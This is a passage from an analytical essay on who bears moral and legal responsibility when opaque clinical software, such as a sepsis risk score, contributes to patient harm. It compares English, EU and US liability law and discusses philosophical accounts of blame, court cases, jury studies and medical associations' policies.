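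The programmer may well deserve no blame, despite having had both control and knowledge. The designers chose how to balance the two kinds of error, and they knew that some healthy people would get a false diagnosis, though not which ones. If that was the right choice, they have a good justification for the harm. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it cannot guarantee that the machine will make no mistakes. But people are often responsible for risks without knowing who will suffer, as when a driver speeds past a school.

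### When the developer understands the system

Matthias's argument does not fit a simple sepsis score. The score's weights stay the same until someone changes them, and the developer can calculate the output for any patient. Matthias accepted that programmers are responsible for a program's mistakes when they can inspect and correct every line. The argument is stronger for a system that keeps learning in the hospital, or for a large network that its developer cannot interpret.

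With a simple score, the problem is largely that the nurse must answer for harm without understanding the score, while the engineers who understand it need not answer. But the nurse does have some relevant knowledge, such as which drugs the patient takes, and the company may have to answer to a medical-device regulator even if its engineers do not.

Mishra distinguishes two kinds of gap. In a weak gap, everyone follows the current standards and a patient is still harmed, though better standards might have prevented it. In a strong gap, even ideal standards would not have prevented the harm. The sepsis case would be a weak gap if no standard required developers to test a score in patients taking common heart drugs, and the remedy would be to write that standard. A strong gap may need no remedy as far as blame is concerned, since patients sometimes die under the best available treatment without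 anyone being at fault.

Matthias's own concern seems to have moved towards companies. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. The problem with proprietary clinical software is much closer to that of a company that can avoid answering for what it knows than to that of a lift whose behaviour nobody could have predicted.

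### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Blame may fall on clinicians simply because they are closest to the patient. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

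Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks after learning of the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

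Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish argues that the attention to the operators' mistakes hid the decisions of the designers, managers and regulators, but does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

A nurse who trusts a low sepsis score is in a similar position, because the screen leaves out what the nurse would need to know to doubt the score. The nurse may still deserve blame, since the idea of a moral crumple zone only describes where blame tends to fall. Whether someone deserves it depends on what that person could have seen and done.

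Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make the related argument that clinicians in British healthcare can absorb liability for AI advice they had no part in producing, just as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Lawton, who is in charge of clinical AI at an English hospital trust, listed being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest. In the usual arrangement, the AI recommends something, and the clinician either accepts it or substitutes their own decision. NHS guidance leaves the final decision with the clinician.

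Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to the driver of a partly self-driving car. They note that in many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before impact, which left the driver no time to react safely. A clinician usually has more time, but it is of little use to someone who doesn't know, for example, that a diabetes system is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

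The harm to clinicians goes beyond lawsuits. Those involved in a patient's injury often feel responsible even when the fault lies with the organisation, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, or die by suicide. Learning from the incident can help them cope. Lawton and colleagues fear that clinicians will learn little from an AI error they cannot understand, except to stop using the AI.

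One proposal is to redesign the systems so that clinicians have more say. Instead of recommending insulin, a diabetes system could predict how each treatment would affect blood tests or the risk of a heart attack, and the clinician and patient could decide together. This would probably help when there is time to talk. But a prediction can be just as opaque as a recommendation, and staff may still act on it. The woman with sepsis waited because of a risk rating, although no software had told the staff to delay.

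### Choosing to rely on the tool

The opposing view is that clinicians are responsible for choosing to use a tool they do not understand, just as surgeons are responsible for choosing to operate with a device whose engineering only the manufacturer understands. Clinicians can ask how well the tool works and refuse to use it if the answer is poor.

Mishra's thesis supports much of this view. Mishra argues that medicine could develop a standard of care for opaque systems based on their track records. Doctors would learn how much to adjust their opinion based on a system's output, much as they do with test results. If patients did at least as well under this standard, other doctors could judge whether a colleague had followed it, and nobody would need to know how the system worked.

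Such a standard could also make clinicians responsible for ignoring good advice. Mishra imagines a doctor who disagrees with an equally accurate diagnostic system and instinctively sticks to their own diagnosis, which turns out to be wrong and harms the patient. The doctor seems careless for not having thought about how to handle the disagreement. Yet some philosophers who have thought about such disagreements for years also defend sticking to one's own view, partly because it seems intuitively right. Mishra does not settle whether the doctor is to blame.

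Clinicians are responsible for their choice of tool when they have a real choice and decent information, but many do not. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) describes how pressure to use a system could build up. A national body advises that clinicians may use it, the hospital buys it, the doctor's insurer expects the doctor to use it, and the patient asks for it. The doctor can still refuse, but not without consequences. A nurse whose hospital switched on an alert years ago may never have chosen to use it.

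Even a free and informed choice by the clinician would not clear the developer of blame, because one person's blame does not by itself reduce another's. If two people carelessly leave a gate open and a child wanders onto the road, each is responsible for their own carelessness.

### Sharing responsibility with the company

Smith and colleagues argue that software companies should share the moral responsibility. A company that sells clinical decision support intends to influence the care of patients, so it should accept a duty of care towards them, as clinicians do. If it fails in that duty, it can deserve blame for the results. Smith and colleagues set two conditions for blame, that the company acted voluntarily and that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Companies choose to sell these systems, and they can foresee that a system will sometimes be wrong and that a clinician will sometimes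 fail to notice.

Smith and colleagues think a company removes only part of its responsibility by warning clinicians to check every output. The company sells the system as able to detect things clinicians cannot, yet expects clinicians to detect the system's mistakes. Clinicians are then at fault whether they follow a wrong output or reject a correct one. They would still be to blame for reckless decisions or for following an obviously dangerous recommendation.

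The paper proposes that companies, clinicians and hospitals agree on how to share responsibility before anyone uses a system. Clinicians from outside the company would examine the system and publish their findings. After an incident, each party's share would depend on what it had done. The aim would be to compensate the patient and prevent a repeat, rather than find one person to punish.

Smith and colleagues argue that it matters who is to blame even if the patient receives compensation, because a lawsuit can damage a clinician who pays nothing, and a company that never has to answer for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Since it may be impossible to tell which engineer caused an error, they would hold the company collectively responsible.

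Their main argument concerns systems so complex that nobody can predict a particular mistake. They call such mistakes "foreseeably unforeseeable" because a company can foresee that there will be some. They accept that their argument would be weaker if clinicians could understand the system. When only the developer understands it, the argument for blaming the company is stronger than the one they make, because the developer can foresee more than the general possibility of error. The developer of a simple sepsis score, for example, can tell from the formula which patients are likely to get a misleading score.

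The proposal's weakness is that it does not set out how to divide responsibility when the parties disagree. A company with good lawyers might negotiate a very small share for itself in advance. Sharing responsibility could also make it easier for everyone to feel only slightly responsible. To avoid this, the agreement would have to specify who does each task, such as testing the system in patients on beta-blockers and telling the night staff the results.

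### Four versions of one harm

Suppose the woman with sepsis dies after staff make her wait because of a low score. The score was low because beta-blockers had slowed her heart. The four versions below have the same formula, delay and death, but differ in what people knew.

| | Developer | Hospital | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Knew of the flaw and hid it | Had no warning | Had no warning |
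| In the manual | Described the flaw in a long manual | Had the manual but did not read it | Could have asked for the manual |
| Not passed on | Warned the hospital clearly | Knew and did not tell staff | Had no warning |
| Not looked for | Could have found the flaw but ran no test | Could have tested the score too | Had no warning |

If the developer hid the flaw, it deserves most of the blame. The nurse chose to rely on the score, but based that choice on false information about when it was safe to do so. There is no responsibility gap, because the developer had control and knowledge. The nurse might still be partly to blame if the woman was visibly getting worse and nobody went to look at her.

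A real company, Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic records to American doctors, did something arguably worse. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted that it had taken kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain treatment that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and it had let the manufacturer influence the alert's design.

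The doctors did not know that a drug company had paid for the alert. They could read it, but even a full account of the rules that triggered it might have looked like ordinary medical advice. Doctors were still responsible for prescribing opioids to patients who did not need them, because the dangers of these drugs were well known. But they had reason to assume that advice in a medical record was there for the patient's benefit, and the company exploited that assumption.

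If the developer described the flaw in a manual that nobody read, the blame is more evenly spread. The developer was honest, but it could easily foresee that a nurse in an emergency department would not read a long manual. It should have displayed a warning beside the score for patients on beta-blockers, if it could. Somebody at the hospital should also have read the manual before switching the system on. The nurse's share is small, because the nurse could have found the warning only by asking for a manual that few nurses would know existed. It would be larger if the warning had been on a one-page summary that all staff had to read.

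If the hospital received a clear warning and did not pass it on, the hospital is mainly to blame, because its managers knew about the danger and controlled what staff learned. The managers at Three Mile Island were in much the same position. Blaming the developer just because it is a software company would be as unfair as blaming the nurse just for being there. The developer would share the blame only if it had learned that its warnings were not reaching staff and had done nothing.

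The developer that never looked for the flaw has the most plausible excuse, because it did not know about it. But a competent team with a doctor on it should have thought to test the score in patients on beta-blockers, since the score depends so heavily on heart rate. The developer's failure to run that test was a benighting act. The hospital could also have tested the score, but it had less reason to suspect a problem, particularly if the developer kept the formula secret.

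This version also shows why blame should not depend only on what a company knew. If it did, a company could escape blame by avoiding tests that might reveal a problem. Smith and colleagues prevent this by asking what a diligent company should have foreseen. Deliberately avoiding the test would be almost as bad as hiding the result. If the cause had instead been a rare drug interaction that no reasonable test would have detected, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

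### What clinicians and developers think

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, held interviews and focus groups with 40 people at one NHS trust in the West Midlands, including clinicians, laboratory staff, administrators and AI developers. Twenty-eight (70%) thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) thought accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution. At least 11 people must have held both views, so they evidently saw no contradiction between holding clinicians primarily responsible and sharing some of the accountability.

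Some doctors worried about who would be blamed in practice. One who used AI to read chest X-rays said that if the AI wrongly led to invasive tests, "patients might blame me, not the system". A developer asked whether a triage system that gave a patient the wrong priority would count as "a user error or an algorithmic fault", and wanted an agreed procedure for reporting such cases.

The developers described their systems as assistants, and one said that a feedback loop that lets clinicians question a suggestion "helps trace accountability". An administrator said the trust recorded every AI recommendation and whether staff followed it, and investigated both the software and the staff if errors kept happening. Such records could help show whether a nurse was careless or a score was misleading. But staff were concerned that the AI's logs were not part of the trust's process for investigating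 serious incidents.

The study suggests that many clinicians would accept responsibility for their decisions if others also had to answer for the software. However, it covers one trust, and a majority opinion cannot settle who deserves blame.

Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, propose that each organisation answer for its own products, such as the data, the model or the treatment plan, and for how it made them. Clinicians and the AI team would be jointly accountable for the decision about the patient, because the AI affects clinicians' control over the decision and their understanding of it. They think this would reduce scapegoating. They also cite a concern that making developers alone legally accountable could cause conflict between institutions and turn people against AI. They have not yet tested the framework in practice.

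Joint accountability for the decision itself seems hard to carry out, because an engineer who has never heard of the patient cannot justify making her wait, and a nurse cannot explain why the model gave her heart rate the weight it did. It would make more sense for the nurse to explain the decision, the developer to explain the score, and the hospital to explain why a low score moved patients down the queue. All three would have to appear before the same inquiry, but Bagave and colleagues point out that no single body currently oversees the whole system.

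They also want developers to use explanations of the AI's outputs to help the two sides communicate. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that post hoc explanations can instead weaken accountability. An algorithm that seems to give reasons may itself seem blameworthy, which draws attention away from its developers. Explanations can also make the people affected by a decision seem to have more control than they do, and designers could use this to shift responsibility onto those people.

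The same could happen to a nurse. If the screen had listed "normal heart rate" as a reason for the low score, an inquiry might conclude that the nurse should have thought of beta-blockers. That would be reasonable if the nurse had the time to read the explanation and the training to understand it. Otherwise, the developer would have made the nurse accountable for more without making the mistake much easier to catch.

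## Who is legally liable when a patient is harmed

The party that deserves the blame is not always legally liable. A software company can be badly at fault and still owe the patient nothing, partly because some countries' laws may not treat its software as a product.

Suppose the woman whose beta-blocker kept her sepsis score low survives with permanent kidney damage and sues. Staff made her wait because the software rated her "low risk". The developer can see from the formula why she got that rating, but it never tested the score in patients on beta-blockers and did not warn the hospital about them. Her chances of being compensated, and of learning why she was rated low risk, differ between England, the European Union and the United States.

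### Negligence in England

In England the patient would probably sue the hospital first, because employers are liable for their staff's negligence. She would have to prove that the staff failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Both must be more likely than not.

The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. The leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Staff gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs and without holding him down, and he was severely injured. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the hospital won. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper practice.

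This test could protect doctors who followed a bad practice if their whole profession shared it. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that the professional opinion supporting a doctor must also have a logical basis. The case concerned a child who died after doctors did not insert a breathing tube, and the court accepted their reasons. But *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) points out that judges have since used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use an available diagnostic test.

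The hospital would therefore look for expert witnesses to say that responsible emergency staff would also have let her wait. Such witnesses should be easy to find if many hospitals use the score in the same way. Her lawyers could answer that the practice is illogical, because every doctor knows that beta-blockers slow the heart and nobody had checked how the score handled them. This is a good argument against the hospital's decision to use the score to order the queue, but a weaker one against a nurse who could not have known that the score relied on heart rate.

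Even if she proved carelessness, she could lose on causation, since some patients develop kidney damage despite prompt treatment. Let *d* be the risk of this damage when treatment is delayed and *p* the risk when it is prompt. If delay only ever makes things worse, the share of injured patients in the delayed group who would have escaped injury with prompt treatment is

(*d* − *p*) / *d* = 1 − *p*/*d*

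Delay caused more than half of the injuries among delayed patients only if it more than doubled the risk. If delay raises the risk from 20% to 30%, only a third of the injured patients were injured because of it, and a claim based on these figures alone would fail. If it raises the risk from 10% to 30%, the share is two-thirds. According to Berz, a court considered a "doubling of the risk" test in a 2002 case about contraceptive pills, but English judges remain reluctant to accept statistics in place of proof about the individual.

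### When a doctor may, must or must not follow a tool

English courts have had little chance to apply Bolam and Bolitho to clinical AI, so lawyers have to work out what the tests imply. Berz argues that a tool's greater average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to use it or to accept its output. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. It may also do worse for patients who were rare in its training data, in which case using it would help the majority but harm a minority.

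The article proposes two requirements for openness. "Pre-deployment transparency" means that users can learn the tool's purpose, the source of its data and the limits of its performance before anyone uses it. "Post-deployment interpretability" means that a clinician can understand in clinical terms why the tool gave a particular output, without needing to understand the whole algorithm. If the tool estimates a tumour risk of 0.72, the screen might show that the estimate is based mainly on the lesion's size and growth. It might also show how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient resembles those in the training data.

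These requirements combine with approval by a regulator and endorsement by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes guidance for the health service.

| The clinician | Conditions |
|---|---|
| May use the tool | A regulator has approved it, the patient has given informed consent, and the clinician still exercises judgement |
| Must normally use it | In addition, a body such as NICE recommends it, and the developer has disclosed its scope, data and limits |
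| Must normally follow its output, or give a good reason for departing from it | In addition, the patient falls within its scope, and the clinician can understand why it gave that output |
| Must not simply rely on it | The tool is outside its intended scope, known to be inconsistent or untested in such patients, or other evidence contradicts it |

A doctor who declines to use a recommended tool needs a better reason than unease. Berz would accept as a reason that the tool was unavailable, that the patient refused it or differed from the patients it was designed for, or that there was evidence of bias in its training data.

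Consent law also gives developers an incentive not to test their tools in some patient groups. English law requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant, so a doctor may have to tell a patient that a tool is known to be less accurate for the patient's group. The doctor may have no such duty if nobody has tested the tool in that group. For example, if a developer avoids testing its score in patients on beta-blockers, the doctor has nothing definite to disclose to them.

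The article's example of a missed diagnosis resembles the sepsis case. A tool fails to flag a brain tumour, the doctor orders no further tests, and the delay does irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the tool, following it would ordinarily be reasonable, but the doctor would still have to consider its known limits and the patient's other symptoms. Where a mistake could be grave and the tool gives no discernible reason for its output, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further. If an examination or another test independently supports the output, relying on it is reasonable even though the doctor can't see how the tool produced it.

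By these standards, the hospital would struggle to defend the delay in treating the woman with sepsis, because it had no account of the score's limits and staff saw only the words "low risk". Berz also thinks reliance is more dangerous when a tool's main purpose is to speed up work, as with software that sorts a queue, than when it improves diagnosis.

The weakest part of the proposal is its reliance on post hoc explanations. It suggests using Shapley values and saliency maps to connect the calculation to the clinician's reasoning, but concedes that such displays can overwhelm people. In the experiment with biased models of respiratory failure, explanations did not significantly affect whether clinicians noticed the bias. If a court held that a heat map was enough to create a duty to follow the output, it would be asking more of clinicians than the evidence supports. A plain statement that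 the score is too low in patients on beta-blockers would be a better basis for such a duty.

### What a court can infer from missing records

The woman must prove her case, but other people hold most of the evidence. English courts can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have counted against the party who should have kept it.

In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments, which made it harder for the claimant to show how loud the workplace had been. The Court of Appeal judged his evidence more generously and the employer's more sceptically because the employer had created the gap in the evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, the court declined to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted from a missing call log because nobody had been under a duty to preserve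 it.

Berz suggests applying the same reasoning to AI. If a hospital had a duty to record a score's inputs and how staff responded, but kept no record, a judge could assume that both would have counted against the hospital. The burden of proof would formally stay with the patient.

The woman could also argue *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer negligence from the accident alone. This argument works when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, but it is much less promising here because even a good score misses some cases and because the developer, the hospital and the staff each controlled part of what happened.

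Adverse inference applies more naturally to the hospital than to the developer. The hospital can log a heart rate of 85 and a score of 9%, but it cannot record a formula it has never seen. If the patient sues only the hospital, the developer's silence is not the hospital's fault. An English court can order a company outside the lawsuit to hand over relevant documents, which might include the formula, though an engineer who can explain the formula would be more useful.

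Logs may also be deleted before a patient sues. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an injured patient in England usually has three years to sue. If England adopted a similar minimum, a hospital could comply with it and still have no logs to show the court.

### Suing the software company in England

She could also sue the developer for negligence, but would have to prove that it had been careless. Its failure to test for beta-blockers would help her prove this. If the software were a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, she would not need to prove carelessness, because the Act makes producers strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in their products.

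The Act covers goods, and stand-alone software may not qualify because it is not a physical thing. According to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), a court has held that software is not a product under the Act, although the position is not completely settled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on AI in early 2026. In its draft statement, it said that the Act would apply to AI built into a product such as a smart fridge, but largely not to stand-alone AI. The final version was due in July.

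Oddly, this means the woman could sue the manufacturer under the Act if a bedside monitor with the sepsis formula built in injured her, but probably could not if the hospital ran the same formula on its ordinary computers.

The Medical Protection Society, a not-for-profit that defends doctors and other health professionals, wants Parliament to close the gap. According to Phillips, its 2026 paper argues that clinicians could face a negligence claim for rejecting good AI advice and become a "liability sink" if they follow bad advice. It contrasts English law with EU law, which now covers AI. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has said it plans to review product liability.

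Strict liability would help this patient, but Phillips sees advantages in negligence. A judge can examine everyone involved, including a hospital that bought the tool without assessing it and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy, and can hold both responsible. One disadvantage is that nobody yet knows what a "reasonable" hospital must do before switching on a sepsis score, and the guidance that professional bodies write now may decide this. Patients may also find that the company is insolvent or based abroad.

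### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes strict liability for products and expressly includes software, whether a company supplies it on a device or over the internet. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write its rules into national law. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that the directive treats companies that build AI into medical devices as manufacturers.

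The woman would have to show that the score was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and the people who will use it, among other things.

One missed case does not prove a defect, since no one can expect a sepsis score to catch them all. Her stronger argument is that people are entitled to expect a score for adult emergency patients to work in those taking a common heart drug, or at least to come with a warning. Even a warning might not protect the developer, because the directive's preamble says that a company cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

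Two of its rules deal directly with a developer that knows more than the patient:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand.
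- **Presumptions.** The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose what it should, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. It can also presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble gives AI as an example of a complex product and says that claimants do not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

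For a simple sepsis score, disclosure probably matters more than the presumptions. The developer could not easily claim that a score made up of a few weights is too complicated to explain. Once it disclosed the weights it had kept secret, her expert could recalculate the score with a heart rate of 125 instead of 85 and show that the alert would have gone off. If the developer refused to disclose them, the court would presume that the score was defective.

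The developer could try the development-risk defence, which many member states allow. It would have to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence might work for an obscure failure in a neural network, but doctors have known for decades that beta-blockers slow the heart. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so the company cannot rely on its own failure to look.

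The manufacturer could not reduce what it owes the injured patient by pointing out that a nurse should have noticed she was ill, although it might recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. Nor could it rely on a contract in which the hospital accepted all responsibility, because a contract cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Epic's second sepsis model can learn from each hospital's own records. A hospital that retrains it using only the developer's steps would have a good argument that the developer remained in control. The hospital would be at greater risk of liability if it rewrote the inputs on its own.

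Under the directive, national law still determines whether the hospital or nurse was negligent. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. The proposal would have offered little help here anyway because, as Berz notes, it assumed that a clinician who acts on AI advice raises no special legal difficulty. Berz disagrees, because clinicians may be unable to understand or question that advice.

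EU law may still give some help to a patient suing the hospital. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the Court of Justice allowed national courts to rely on circumstantial evidence where medical research could neither confirm nor rule out a link between a vaccine and a patient's illness. Berz argues that the same approach could apply where a hospital fails to keep the records the AI Act requires. In Germany, breaking a rule designed to protect patients can itself be grounds for damages.

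The directive does not cover older products. A sepsis score that went on the market in 2024 falls under rules from 1985, which did not clearly include software. For some years, two patients with the same injury could have different rights if the directive covered only one of their hospitals' systems.

### Malpractice and product claims in the United States

American malpractice law varies by state, but liability generally depends on whether the clinician fell below the standard of care and whether that caused the injury. Each side usually calls clinicians as expert witnesses. A doctor can hardly be negligent today merely for not using AI, but Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include using it. Doctors who ignore a widely used sepsis score might then have to explain why.

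The woman could bring a product claim against the developer for a faulty design or a failure to warn. She would meet several obstacles:

- American courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than a product, though some have recently let product claims against software companies go ahead.
- If the FDA approved a device through its most demanding process, federal law blocks many state claims about its safety, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Most AI devices go through a lighter review that usually does not have this effect. The Epic sepsis model had no FDA clearance at all, according to Cognizant.
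- Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device generally has to warn the doctor and not the patient.

The learned intermediary rule makes sense for drugs. A doctor who knows that a drug is dangerous in kidney failure can check the patient's kidneys and decide whether to prescribe it. The patient would have trouble using a technical warning, but the doctor can interpret it.

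The learned intermediary rule suits opaque software less well, because it assumes that the doctor understands the product. A doctor would learn almost nothing about a patient on beta-blockers from a warning that "performance may vary in some populations." A court could find such a warning inadequate, and the rule would then not protect the company. If the company had described the flaw clearly in a manual, it might argue that it had met its duty and that the hospital was at fault if nobody read the manual. In this case the company gave no warning, so the rule should not protect it.

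In American courts, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath before trial. If the patient sues the developer, her lawyers can therefore ask its engineers why a heart rate of 85 kept her score low. But most such cases settle, and if the settlement is confidential, other hospitals that use the score may not learn what her lawyers found.

### A heart screening in Alabama

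No court appears to have decided who is liable when a clinician follows a machine-learning output that the developer could explain and the clinician could not. The closest American decision is the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (available on Justia). The software in that case applied fixed screening protocols, and the ruling does not describe it as machine learning.

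Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic for heart tests in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic took up to 31 measurements from each patient and sent them to HeartWise, a company in Texas. HeartWise staff entered them into the company's proprietary software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal and produced a report.

The report listed the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's heart as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later, and a private autopsy found an inherited heart muscle disease. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

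HeartWise and the clinic could each say that the other was responsible for the medical judgement. HeartWise's representative testified that no independent doctor checked the data before the report went back, because the company did not practise medicine. The clinic's staff could point to the word "normal" on the report.

Sampson's widow sued both, and the trial court dismissed the case. On appeal, HeartWise won on the negligence claim. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that HeartWise's software licence made the clinic responsible for interpreting scans, and says such terms may be a useful defence for companies. It also recommends that companies' marketing and training describe AI as an aid to medical judgement, not a replacement for it.

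But the court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what the company said about its programme. HeartWise had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, but only because those defendants had never asked the trial court to dismiss them.

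The ruling therefore did not establish that anyone had been negligent or dishonest. It does suggest that a company may reduce its legal risk if its contract leaves the final decision to doctors, but increase it if its advertising makes bigger claims to patients. A patient with sepsis has usually seen no advertising for the hospital's software, so the woman could not easily make the same fraud claim.

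### How jurors might react

Juries decide most American malpractice trials, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor's treatment harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice.

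When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment. Following AI advice was therefore less risky for doctors than many lawyers had assumed.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025) is closer to the sepsis case because it concerns a missed diagnosis. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told 1,334 people about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some heard that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and some that an AI had found it. Two further groups also learned the AI's error rate. The table shows the approximate share of each group that sided with the patient.

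| What participants heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the cases it clears | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Rejecting a correct AI warning clearly hurt the radiologist's legal position. Agreeing with the AI when it was wrong made no significant difference compared with using no AI. The Medical Protection Society fears that clinicians will suffer whether they follow the AI or reject it, but these results support that fear only for rejecting it.

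Learning the error rates made participants more lenient, clearly so in the brain bleed case. Such rates could mislead a jury in the sepsis case. Suppose the hospital told jurors that only 1% of patients with a low score turn out to have sepsis. That might be true across all its patients, even if the rate were much higher among those on beta-blockers. The woman's lawyers could correct the impression only if somebody had measured the rate in that group or the developer had explained the formula.

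The participants read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. The results are also weak evidence about England, where judges decide medical negligence claims without a jury.

### What American doctors are asking for

Clear liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build physicians' trust in AI, according to a survey by the American Medical Association (2026).

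In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA argues physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and use is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause might oblige a hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, even when the software was at fault.

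Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a separate framework from the same month, on AI that performs clinical functions. The framework would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are close to the philosophers' conditions of control and knowledge.

The association went further on 9 November, when its House of Delegates voted to seek new laws. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the laws would protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice. If a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable.

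Physicians who use a product as intended would also be protected, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

The association represents doctors, so its policy would unsurprisingly move liability away from them. Its case is still good when a hospital makes doctors use a tool whose weaknesses nobody has disclosed. Protecting doctors who reject the AI's advice would also counter the bias that Bernstein and colleagues found, since jurors who know that the AI was right may forget how many false alarms it gives.

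A patient could be left without compensation if the doctor has immunity and the company can argue that its software is not a product or that its licence left the decision to the doctor. If doctors are given immunity, patients should therefore have a workable claim against the company, and the insurance requirement is important for the same reason. Immunity that covered doctors both when they followed AI and when they ignored it would also weaken their incentive to examine the patient. The policy as reported refers to physicians, so it may not cover the nurses who answer most sepsis alerts.

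Hospitals and manufacturers have mainly addressed oversight. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because hospitals cannot easily find flaws in a black box. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid imposing monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk.

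Hospitals in California cannot pass on all of their liability for AI. According to Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, the state's new laws will hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for how AI performs in patient care.

### What each system does with the developer's knowledge

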